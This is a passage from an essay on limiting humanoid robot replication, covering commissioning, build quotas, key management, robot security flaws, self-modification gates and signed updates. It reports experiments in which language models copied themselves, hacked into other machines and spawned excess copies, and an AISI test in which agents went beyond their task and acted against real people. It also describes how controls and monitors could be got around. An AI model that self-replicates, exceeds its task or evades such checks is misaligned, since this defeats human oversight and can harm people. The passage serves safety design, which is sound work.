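Commercial pressure mostly works against separating the stages of production. *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem* (Shen, 2026) contrasts American companies that develop their own technology with Chinese companies that rely on nearby suppliers. The American approach brings the stages under one owner. The Chinese approach leaves them with separate owners in one country, whose government could direct all the suppliers at once. China supplied 97 percent of the roughly 19,100 humanoids delivered worldwide in the first half of 2026, according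 to The News International's article on robot parts.

### Bodies that start out inert

A new body could leave the assembly line able only to test its joints slowly and request an identity. It could not do any other work until an outside authority commissioned it. This would prevent a plant or a group of robots that had the parts to assemble a body from putting it to work without approval.

Plant breeders have tried something similar. In a tobacco experiment that Freitas and Merkle describe, researchers inserted one gene that prevents seeds from germinating and a second that suppresses the first. Plants with both genes reproduce normally, but when they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds cannot grow. The seeds cannot live without something extra, which is also the idea behind commissioning. However, Freitas and Merkle report only limited success for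 such "terminator" techniques, which are meant to stop modified crops from spreading.

The daily burden would be small as long as the authority's computers worked. At Liuzhou's rate of one robot every ten minutes, an eight-hour failure would leave 48 finished bodies waiting. Owners would face a more lasting burden, because they would need the authority's cooperation to replace a main computer or bring a stored robot into service in an emergency.

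Since the lock is in the electronics, someone could replace the main computer and still drive the same motors. To make this harder, designers could apply the Foresight rule about subassemblies and have each joint's drive board accept commands only from a commissioned computer. An intruder would then have to replace more than 40 boards. Phone makers pair parts with handsets in a similar way, and independent repairers complain that it stops them from using good components.

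### Quotas, and copies that cannot grant them

A *build quota* is a signed permission to make a fixed number of robots of a stated model by a stated date. Freitas and Merkle discuss older, cruder limits, including a counter inside the replicator that cuts its power after a set number of copies and an expiry date for the ability to replicate. They warn that neither a limit on generations nor a limit on each machine's offspring is enough alone. If each robot can make two copies and the line ends after three generations, the total is 15 robots, including the first. Without the generation limit, each generation would be twice as large as the last, indefinitely. If each robot could instead make 100 copies, three generations would bring the total to 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000, or more than a million.

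A quota avoids this problem by limiting the total directly, but only if the new robots cannot grant permissions themselves. If someone approves ten robots and each new robot may approve ten more, there will be 1,110 new robots after three generations, all with valid permissions. Each robot's certificate should therefore state that its holder cannot sign certificates for others.

A rule that robot copies may not grant permissions works only if the software in the new bodies enforces it. Website certificates have a similar rule, with a field that marks whether the holder may issue other certificates. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Microsoft's Internet Explorer did not check this field, so anyone with an ordinary certificate for one website could issue a certificate for another that the browser would accept.

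Manufacturers also have a reason to request larger quotas than they need, since running out would stop production. Unused units are then worth stealing. An early expiry date limits the risk of theft, but it gives the authority more applications to examine and more pressure to approve them without much thought.

### One permission, from order to working robot

The procedure below is a proposal for humanoids, though makers of phones and other connected devices already use most of its techniques. Suppose a group of hospitals orders 500 robots. The plant sends the authority a request that lists the model, its hardware and software versions, the number of robots, the assembly line and a completion date. If the authority agrees, it signs a quota containing those details and a unique reference number. The signature prevents anyone from changing 500 to 5,000, and a different plant could not use the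 quota because the quota names the assembly line.

The plant passes the quota to the security chip supplier, which checks the signature and ships 500 chips, with perhaps ten spares. Each chip has a serial number and has generated its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. The supplier gives the authority a list of serial numbers and matching public keys. Gearboxes also have serial numbers. As workers and machines assemble each body, a scanner adds the body's parts to a build record. An auditor can later compare the parts shipped with the parts fitted.

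A completed body starts in a restricted mode that permits little beyond factory tests. The chip proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge from the authority. The authority then checks that the quota is still valid and has units left, that the chip is on the supplier's list, and that no other robot has used the chip.

If everything is in order, the authority reduces the quota from 500 to 499 and issues an *identity certificate*, a signed file that links the robot's serial number to the chip's public key. It has to do both in a single transaction, because if its computer crashed after issuing the certificate but before reducing the quota, the plant could make two robots with one unit of quota. The new body checks the certificate against the authority's public key, which is stored where the plant cannot overwrite it. It then loads the approved software and becomes a working robot.

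The authority should keep the count, because if it were kept on the plant's own computer, someone could restore last week's backup and recover quota the plant had already used. A plant will also want quota back when a robot fails its final test, but a dishonest plant could report working robots as scrap and build replacements. The authority should therefore cancel the scrapped robot's certificate and receive its chip before adding one to the quota. When a technician replaces a damaged chip during a repair, the count does not change and the old chip goes out of use.

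### The reproduction number

These rules will sometimes fail, and a simple calculation shows how much failure a system can tolerate. Suppose one rogue robot could assemble k bodies in its working life, and each body has a probability p of being commissioned in spite of the controls. On average the robot then brings about

R = kp

unauthorised working robots. R is the *reproduction number*, a measure that epidemiologists also use for infections. If every new robot has the same k and p, the first robot brings about R others, those bring about R² more, and so on. The expected total T, including the first robot, is

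T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is R times the whole series, so T = 1 + RT, which gives

T = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below one. This is the same sum that gave ten tons of lunar machinery for each ton of imports at 90 percent closure.

With k = 4 and p = 0.05, R is 0.2 and the expected total is 1.25 robots. The total rises to 5 at p = 0.2, where R is 0.8, and to 25 at p = 0.24. At p = 0.25, R reaches one and the sum has no finite value. A small error in p could therefore turn a system with an expected total of five robots into one limited only by the supply of parts.

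The formula also shows why it makes sense to combine rules. Controlled parts and split production reduce k, while commissioning and quotas reduce p. If a rogue robot can get gearboxes for only one body instead of four, R falls from 0.8 to 0.2 even if commissioning does not improve.

### Why the average misleads

Even when the formula's assumptions hold, the total number of robots varies widely around the average. With k = 4 and p = 0.2, the chance that none of the first robot's four bodies works is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The expected total is five robots, but the standard deviation is about nine, because many chains end at once and a few run long. An inspector would therefore learn little about the next incident from seeing ten end quickly.

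A bigger problem is that the formula treats each body as independent of the others. A leaked signing key breaks that assumption, because anyone who holds the authority's private key can issue a certificate that every body accepts. This raises p to nearly one for all of them at once. With k = 4, R is then about 4, and four generations bring the total to about 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 robots.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the key has leaked, and that otherwise p is 0.05. If the key hasn't leaked, the expected total is about 1.25 robots. If it has, the total is 341 after four generations and 5,461 after six. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected total of about 56 robots after six generations, almost all of it from the leak. Averaging p first gives a p of about 0.06 and an expected total of only 1.3, which is far too low.

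Keys have leaked before. In September 2010, someone published the master key for HDCP, the copy protection on HDMI video connections. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine. Anyone with the right skills could then generate keys that ordinary televisions accepted.

Controlling the supply of parts would still offer some protection after a key leaks. If there are only enough gearboxes for one extra body for every two rogue robots, k is 0.5, and the expected total is two even if p is 1. This works only if the leaked key can't also be used to order parts. In the procedure above it could be, because the chip company ships parts when it sees a signed quota. The authority should therefore sign quotas and certificates with separate keys, preferably kept by separate people, and the gearbox suppliers should confirm orders independently.

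### Substitutes, and the value of delay

Controlled parts keep k low only while robots have no substitute for them. Many of the people looking for substitutes work for humanoid companies and their suppliers, which also want to avoid depending on scarce parts. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the newsletter evidenceengineering, found that the American robot maker Figure AI had filed seven patents on cycloidal reducers, which use a wobbling disc instead of the flexible toothed cup in the usual gearbox. It also found that the appliance makers Gree, LG and Midea dominate patents on motors without rare earths. A patent is only weak evidence of a working product, but each substitute that succeeds commercially would remove a possible control.

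For now, mechanical parts remain hard to obtain. Liao (2026) reports in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* that the price war has halved the cost of robot hands but not of high-precision parts. The industry guide humanoid.guide (2026) forecasts that until 2027 or 2028, a shortage of thread-grinding capacity will limit the supply of planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. This suggests recording the grinding machines as well as the screws, because there are far fewer machines and a group of robots would need one to make its own screws.

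Generic chips are a weaker point because a robot's fast processor doesn't have to be made for robots, and graphics cards and car computers are widely sold. Controls on the security chip don't stop a builder who uses one of these and writes new software for it.

Old robots are another source of parts. The humanoids delivered in the first half of 2026 alone contain more than 760,000 joints. Stripping one humanoid to build another doesn't increase the number of humanoids, but it can turn a registered robot into an unregistered one. Using parts from industrial arms or electric bicycles would increase the number. Pairing each drive board with its robot would make salvaged joints less useful, but it would also create more electronic waste and make repairs more expensive.

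Open designs remove the need to steal plans. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, an open-source robot that researchers at the University of California released in 2025, uses 3D-printed gearboxes and components from online shops. It is small and much weaker than an industrial humanoid, but a rogue robot would need only enough strength and accuracy to help build the next one.

Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. He adds that restrictions on nuclear weapons worked in part because the raw materials were scarce, whereas advanced nanotechnology could use carbon, which is abundant. Humanoids fall between the two because processors are easy to buy, but good gearboxes and roller screws will come from a limited number of factories for the next few years.

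Defenders of these rules can reply that a limit only needs to slow replication until somebody notices it. Suppose R is 4 and each generation takes six months. After three years, six generations have turned one robot into 5,461. If the search for substitute parts stretches each generation to 18 months, the same three years produce only two generations and a total of 21 robots, few enough for inspectors to find and collect. R is unchanged, but there are about 260 times fewer robots when the inspectors arrive.

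This delay is a good reason to adopt imperfect controls if someone is watching for attempts to get around them and those attempts leave traces, such as unusual orders or missing parts. The delay may also happen only once, because a group that spends two years developing a substitute gearbox can send the drawings to every other group in a few seconds.

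## Limits on copying a robot's software to other machines

A robot's software can be copied much faster than its body can be built. The learned policy is a file of *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which a fast office network can transfer in about two minutes. If every robot running a copy passed it on to one more robot each hour, the software would take just over 14 hours to reach 19,100 robots, about as many humanoids as manufacturers worldwide delivered in the first half of 2026. It would then stop spreading because there would be no more robots to run it. In practice it would stop much sooner, because different robot models need different software and most robots cannot connect to one another.

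A model in a data centre can choose tasks and send them to many robots at once, so an intruder who takes control of it can direct all of those robots without copying any software. Some control software still has to run close to each robot's motors, because a slow network would delay the corrections that keep the robot balanced.

### A flaw that could pass from robot to robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. It affected two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged robots, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could then infect others nearby without human help, but the demonstration they published only restarted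 a robot.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. According to Pandaily, it also said that its robots are offline by default and need the user's authorisation to connect to the internet. Staying offline helps protect privacy, but it doesn't stop a flaw that spreads over Bluetooth.

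The robots all protected their setup connection with the same built-in keys, which Makris had published in July. When robots share a key, anyone who extracts it from one robot can open all the others. If an expert needs a day to extract a key, opening 10,000 robots would take one day if they share a key, but about 27 years if each has its own.

Giving each robot a separate key doesn't help if a central service releases the keys without checking who owns the robots. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a different route into the G1 EDU, a version of the G1. Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room. Unitree had added an ownership check in July,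 and on 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack. Laflamme has not checked that firmware, but he praised the company's quick response, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

According to the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency, outsiders can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates and could use it to alter an update that a robot would still accept. As of 26 February 2026, this appeared to affect every Unitree product, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

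Separate keys can also fail if their permissions are too broad, as happened with Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud, but anyone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same region. The researcher who found this took control of only one other vacuum, which he owned, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 whose replies suggested that they had the same command feature. The maker corrected the permissions in its cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

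Modern Robotics reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, found confirmed fixes for 127 of 255 robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

### Tying the weights to one robot

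Encrypting the weights in storage makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. Phones and laptops already protect their contents this way. A robot would keep the key in its root of trust and decrypt the weights into working memory when it starts, which works offline. An intruder with full control of the running robot may still be able to read the decrypted weights from working memory.

A manufacturer can also keep the keys that decrypt the weights on a server that releases them only to a device it can identify. If a robot proves its identity with its commissioning certificate and is on the approved list, the server encrypts the weights key so that only that robot's root of trust can open it. Another body cannot use a copy of the weights file, because the server will not send that body a key. The server should also require proof of what software the robot is running, because otherwise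 a genuine robot under an intruder's control would still receive the key.

A robot that loses its connection cannot fetch a new key, so the manufacturer has to decide how long the robot may keep the old one. If the robot erases the key whenever it switches off, a hospital robot that restarts during a network failure will be useless until the network returns. If it may keep the key for 30 days, a thief who keeps the robot offline can use it for up to 30 days.

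Each robot also needs its own keys, including the one that decrypts its model weights. If a manufacturer encrypts the model once and sends every robot the same weights key, a single leak of that key makes every copy of the file readable, even if each robot received the key in a separately encrypted message. Encrypting a 14-gigabyte model separately for 10,000 robots would mean processing 140 terabytes per release, which is feasible for a company with a data centre. Separate keys also work offline. They do not keep the model secret after a successful break-in, since every robot holds the same weights, but they stop the intruder from using one robot's keys to enter the others.

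### Closing the paths between robots

A robot should refuse to install software from another robot, even an identical one. Checking the manufacturer's signature is not enough, because the other robot could pass on a genuine old version with a known flaw, so each installation should also need a signed permit that names the receiving robot and the version. A robot can enforce this rule offline, but it will miss security fixes until it reconnects or a technician brings them. At a remote mine, it might be sensible to let robots relay updates to one another, provided each package comes with a permit for the robot that installs it.

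Restricting a robot's outbound connections limits where it can send a copy of its software. Most robots need to contact only a few addresses, such as the manufacturer's update service and the owner's scheduling system. The building's network equipment should block the rest, since an intruder who controls a robot could change the robot's own settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had to tighten similar restrictions in 2026 after AI agents with internet access went beyond their task in a cybersecurity test and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

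An offline robot can't send anything over the internet, but its radios may still work, so owners should be able to turn off Bluetooth after setup. In 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to do this and to use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

A limit on how many humanoid robots one controller may command is only a proposal, though US aviation rules already allow a remote pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Each robot would obey only a controller with a permit naming that robot, and an outside authority would issue each controller a limited number of permits, such as 20. A fleet of 10,000 robots would then need 500 controllers, and an intruder who took over one controller would gain 20 robots. The authority would also have to approve each new controller, because otherwise a controller could start copies of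 itself and collect 20 more permits for each. The limit would not help if all 500 controllers had the same flaw.

If the connection to the authority fails, a controller on the same site can keep commanding its 20 robots until their permits expire, but it cannot add more. A robot that loses contact with its controller must rely on its onboard software to put down its load and stop safely.

### Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

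A person can copy robot software without help from AI. Controls on copying matter more if the software can also start and complete the process itself. Researchers have tested this ability in language models on ordinary computers, not in robots.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the "self-replicating red line". They gave two openly available models software tools and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 9 of 10. The models already had their own files and a computer they were allowed to use, so the trials tested copying and setup but not the ability to obtain a machine.

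*RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues that AISI published in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing them on another computer and continuing to run there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups. The tests ran in a closed environment with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. AISI said that a model that fails some of these tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but that passing all of them would not prove that it can.

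A test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) put 21 model variants, most from 2025 or earlier, in charge of a service on a computer cluster while an automated process kept shutting down their copies. The models had permission to start more, and 18 variants did so in at least some runs, but only seven ever set up a separate service that the process would not shut down. Gemini 2.5 Flash started too many copies in 80 percent of runs, which is a reason to enforce a limit from outside the software, even when it is only carrying out its assigned task.

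*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added a step that the Fudan study left out, requiring models to break into a second computer before installing a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. The Claude models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen model instead. Qwen models that copied their own weights succeeded in up to 33 percent of runs. These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

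In one run, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers had given each target an easily exploited flaw and no defences, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the model would do against well-protected machines. The rates are more worrying for robots, because many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix.

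The newest tests, in Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, used much cheaper hardware: small connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such a replicator might take days to double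 in number, but it would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

Software may spread even when few attempts to copy it succeed, because failed attempts take little effort. In the formula R = kp, k here is the number of robots that one copy can try to enter, and p is the chance of success with each. At a 6 percent success rate, a copy that can reach 20 robots makes an average of 1.2 new copies, enough for the number of copies to grow. If network restrictions leave only five robots within reach, R falls to 0.3. Separate keys would lower R further by reducing p.

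### Machines, money and persistence

Copying files to a permitted machine is relatively easy. Software that spreads without permission also needs more machines, money for any it rents, and persistence, the ability to keep running after a restart or an attempt to remove it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, compares RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues and finds that their results conflict. Neither shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The experiment by Air and colleagues partly fills this gap because its models did obtain new machines, but the researchers supplied the targets and nobody tried to remove the copies.

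Intruding software needs no money to run on a humanoid, because the owner already pays for the electricity and repairs. It is harder to hide there than on a television box, which can run extra software unnoticed for years, because people notice when a robot stops doing its job. But an intruder could avoid attention by letting the robot carry on with its normal work, so owners can't rely on noticing strange behaviour.

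Outside experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. The same keys and network restrictions would help against both threats.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these locks protect weights that the developer has already published. In March 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia published the weights of GR00T N1, a model for controlling humanoids. A developer can withdraw such a model from its website but can't delete the copies that other people have saved. In some runs by Air and colleagues, the agent found the model's weights on a public website and downloaded them, even though it could have copied them from the first computer. Encrypting the weights on that computer would not have stopped it.

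Keeping the best models private only delays the spread of their capabilities. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report put open models in general about four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, according to techUK. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can examine them for faults and a hospital can keep its robots working after the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

Controls on the hardware still apply, because a downloaded model needs a body. If the drive boards accept commands only from a commissioned computer, a model running on another computer cannot move the robot until someone commissions that computer. The manufacturer can also refuse repairs, spare parts and online services to robots with unapproved software, and most hospitals and factories would not give those up. Adapting a model to a particular body also takes work, as Alt and colleagues point out, though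 AI may soon do more of it.

These controls will not stop a determined owner with engineering skills, who can replace the computer and the drive boards, give up the manufacturer's services and run any model. They can still keep the software from spreading, because it would have to enter robots whose owners have left the locks in place. If one owner in a hundred has removed them, a copy that can reach 20 robots has only about a one-in-five chance of reaching an unlocked one. That average could mislead in a university laboratory or a repair shop, where most of the robots within Bluetooth range may be unlocked.

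## Limits on how a robot may change its own software and body

The locks on copying control which robot runs which software, so a robot can change its own software without breaking them. A robot that retrains its walking controller overnight still has the same keys, body and owner, but it may behave differently from the machine its maker tested.

Manufacturers have begun to automate this kind of improvement. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, described a "self-evolving" system in which AI models search research papers, write control code, test it in simulation and install it on physical robots (China Daily, *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution*, 2026). AI systems and engineers score the results, and the scores feed into the next round. In October Wang called the system the company's most important project of the year (Karimov, *Китайские инженеры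 привьют роботам саморазвитие*, 2026). Unitree has a clear motive, since it still has to retrain its robots for every new task (Fortune, 2026).

TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* describes robots that improve "without any input from human engineers". Wang's own statements are more modest. In August he included engineers in the scoring, and in October he said AI would reduce the need for human intervention. His plan concerns Unitree's development work, and he did not announce that robots already sold would rewrite themselves. But the company could run the same loop on a customer's robots if it connected the loop to the robots' updates.

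### A robot's state and the operator that changes it

*Self-evolution* is the usual research term for this kind of self-modification. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, survey the research on it and describe a robot at any moment by five components:

s = (π, Φ, M, W, B)

Here π is the learned policy, M is memory, W is the task workflow and B is the body, matching the four kinds of change described earlier. The survey adds Φ for perception, the software that turns sensor readings into objects and positions. M also includes the robot's learned model of how the world responds to its actions. B is the body as the software represents it, including its calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors.

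An *update operator*, E, produces the next state:

s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ))

The symbol τ counts updates, e is the experience the robot has collected, and θ stands for the settings of the learning process, such as how quickly it learns. These settings can also change, so a robot may alter how it improves.

The robot acts within milliseconds or seconds, and its state stays fixed while it acts. Updates come hours or months apart, which leaves time to test them. A robot may have to catch its balance immediately, but it can usually wait a day for a better way to hold a cup.

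Each change must fall within the *admissible region*, C(s), which is the set of changes that meet the robot's safety requirements. An *update gate* is the set of tests used to check whether a proposed change meets those requirements. If the change fails, the robot keeps its current software, even if the new version does its job much better.

### Five layers of checks

Nguyen and colleagues arrange the checks in five layers, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources to run. The first is a limit on step size, which they call a *trust region*. An update that changes the robot too much fails before simulation. Engineers could measure the step by giving the old and new policies the same recorded situations and comparing their joint commands. Counting the changed weights would be less useful, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The limit can also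 depend on uncertainty. After someone replaces a gripper, for example, the gate might allow only small corrections to grasping until the robot has gained experience with the new one.

An update that passes then runs in a simulator or a *world model*, a trained network that predicts the results of actions. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. The test becomes less reliable as the simulated robot differs more from the real one, and that difference grows as the real robot wears.

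The third layer forbids the robot from getting worse at any skill on a protected list of safety skills, such as recovering from a push or releasing a trapped hand. Training a network on new tasks can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Rarely used skills are especially vulnerable because the robot's ordinary work would not reveal the damage. Nguyen and colleagues call this layer *monotonicity* and know of no existing humanoid system that explicitly enforces it. Their evidence comes from published research, so a manufacturer could be testing for such losses privately.

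Next, the gate checks whether the robot's goals still match what its operator wants. This matters most when software writes the goals. In Eureka, a system the survey covers, a language model writes *reward functions*, the formulas that score a robot during training. Its formulas beat those of human experts on 83 percent of tasks. A formula that rewards fast deliveries might also reward passing too close to patients. A reviewer can read a formula written as code, but operators rarely write down everything they want, so this check is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test.

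The last layer lets humans pause updates, restore an earlier state and put some components off limits. It surrounds the other four layers and is the only one that still works after an update is installed.

### One update at the gate

Suppose a hospital robot has retrained on a month of its own deliveries. Its certified version completes 90 percent of deliveries and recovers from 99.5 percent of test pushes. The new version completes 94 percent but recovers from only 98.9 percent. The change is small enough to pass the first layer, and the simulation shows no collisions. The third layer blocks the update because fall recovery is on the protected list and has declined.

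The change would raise task success by four percentage points but more than double the number of falls, from 5 to 11 per 1,000 pushes. That is an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the fall rate. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each get pushed once a day, it means six more falls every day.

A scoring system that penalised lost safety without forbidding it could allow this update. If each point of fall recovery counted five times as much as a point of task success, the update would gain 4 and lose 3, for a net +1. A fixed requirement prevents this trade. The month of learning isn't necessarily wasted, because engineers can add pushes to the training data and submit a new version.

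The gate also needs enough trials to detect the loss. With 1,000 pushes for each version, the expected counts are 5 falls for one and 11 for the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size or hide a real one. With 10,000 pushes each, the expected counts are 50 and 110, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. But a rule against any measured loss would be too strict, since an update that left fall recovery unchanged would score slightly worse about half the time. The gate therefore needs a small tolerance, which its designers should set before they see the results.

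### Three thousand trials without a failure

Some skills should almost never fail. Suppose the gate requires a robot to fail to stop for a person in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, a robot whose failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

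n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The robot therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 4,700. At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials on a physical robot take 50 hours for a single skill, which is too long to test a nightly update. Simulation is much faster, but it only sets an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator.

Short demonstrations look like much weaker evidence by this standard. In one experiment that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Unitree G1 crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without failing. By the same calculation, a robot with a failure rate of 14 percent would still complete twenty crossings without failing about 5 percent of the time.

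The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand pushes from the front don't show how the robot handles pushes from the side. The formula also assumes a single candidate, but a self-improving robot can keep submitting new ones. If it submits twenty versions that each have a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and so a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The gate should therefore count failed submissions and require more trials after each one. It should also keep the test cases secret, or the robot may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

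### Twenty small steps

Limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total effect of many updates. If each update may raise the speed of a robot's arm by up to 1 percent, twenty updates can raise it by 22 percent (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so it can rise by 49 percent.

The gate should therefore compare every update with the *certified baseline*, the last version to pass the complete set of tests. If the total allowance is 1 percent and the first update uses all of it, the next must wait for a new certification. Similarly, if the tolerance for fall recovery is 0.1 points, twenty updates could add up to a loss of two points when each is compared with the version before it, but only 0.1 points when each is compared with the baseline.

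Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking a *safety-regression rate*, the share of update steps at which the robot was outside its admissible region. A slightly weak grip and a disabled stop button count equally toward this rate, so inspectors would also need to know the worst violation. No standard benchmark tests whether a humanoid can keep improving while its surroundings and body change.

### A core that updates cannot reach

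The gate will sometimes approve a bad update, so the most important limits should not depend on it. A *protected core* is the software and hardware that no update started by the robot itself may change. It would hold the stop functions, the limits on force and speed, and the public keys that check updates. It works best on a separate processor with its own memory and its own connection to the joint drives. The main computer can send it requests but cannot write to its memory, so a flaw in the learned software does not let that software change the limits. A second processor and its sensors add cost, weight and more parts that can fail.

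The idea of letting a simpler, better-tested controller override an advanced one is older than humanoids and is known as the *Simplex architecture*. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates oversight from control in robots run by AI agents. It uses a software layer outside the agent that checks the agent's actions and can interrupt them. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent of cases. The layer is useful as a second line of defence, but it fails too often to be the only one.

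A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only as much as safety requires. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, which tightens a limit as the robot approaches danger. Suppose a robot's hand is at distance d from a person and must never come closer than d0. The filter can limit the approach speed v to

v ≤ α(d − d0)

where α sets how sharply the hand must slow down. With d0 at 0.2 metres and α at 2 per second, the hand may approach at 1.6 metres per second from one metre away, at 0.2 from 30 centimetres, and not at all from 20. The limit holds whatever the policy has learned, provided that the distance measurement is correct and the motors can slow the arm in time. It ignores what the hand is holding, so a scalpel gets the same 20 centimetres as a towel.

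Balance is harder to protect with a simple formula, because a standing humanoid falls over if the core cuts its power. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained two backup policies for humanoids that do flips. The first abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet, and the second falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Fifty times a second, trained predictors estimate whether the robot can finish the flip or at least land upright, and it falls only if they estimate that it can do neither. When the researchers quadrupled the random variation in their simulation, the flip policy alone led to head contact in 62 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the protective policy.

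However, these backups are hard to keep fixed while the main policy changes. Ju and colleagues trained their predictors on situations that the main policy had produced, and found that using the right training situations affected the switching decisions more than the predictors' design, memory length and sensors combined. Updating the main policy could therefore make a predictor less reliable even if the predictor itself stays the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, recommends testing an updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. Simple limits on speed and force can stay in the core for years, but trained safety software will need new tests whenever the main policy changes, and sometimes retraining, which should require outside approval.

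### Signed updates

An approved update must also reach the robot unaltered. Carmakers have the same problem with the dozens of small computers in a modern car, and Uptane, an open security framework for car updates, is a useful model. It divides authority between two servers. The *image repository* lists all approved software and carries signatures made with keys that the manufacturer keeps offline. The *director* selects the software each car should install, and its keys stay online so that it can respond quickly.

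The car installs a file only if both servers' records match it. An intruder who controls the director can choose an unsuitable combination of genuine files but cannot introduce a new file. Version numbers and expiry dates prevent the intruder from presenting an old release as the latest. Each car also sends the director a signed list of what its computers have installed.

On a humanoid, the repository could list approved policies, skills and perception software, and the director could match them to each robot's body. A robot that trained an improvement itself would send the new file to an outside service, which would run the gate's tests and sign the file if it passed. The robot must not hold the signing key, since it could then approve its own changes. Relying on an outside service makes improvement slower and requires a connection. It may also expose private information, because a file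 trained in someone's home can retain traces of what the robot recorded there. Small calibration changes could skip the service if the robot's protected core checks them against fixed limits.

A check that blocks old software releases can also prevent an owner from restoring one. If an update makes a robot fall more often, its owner will want the previous version back, but that version may have a known security flaw. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in the old version and release it under a new version number, so the robot accepts it with the check still in place.

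### Changes that are easy to remove

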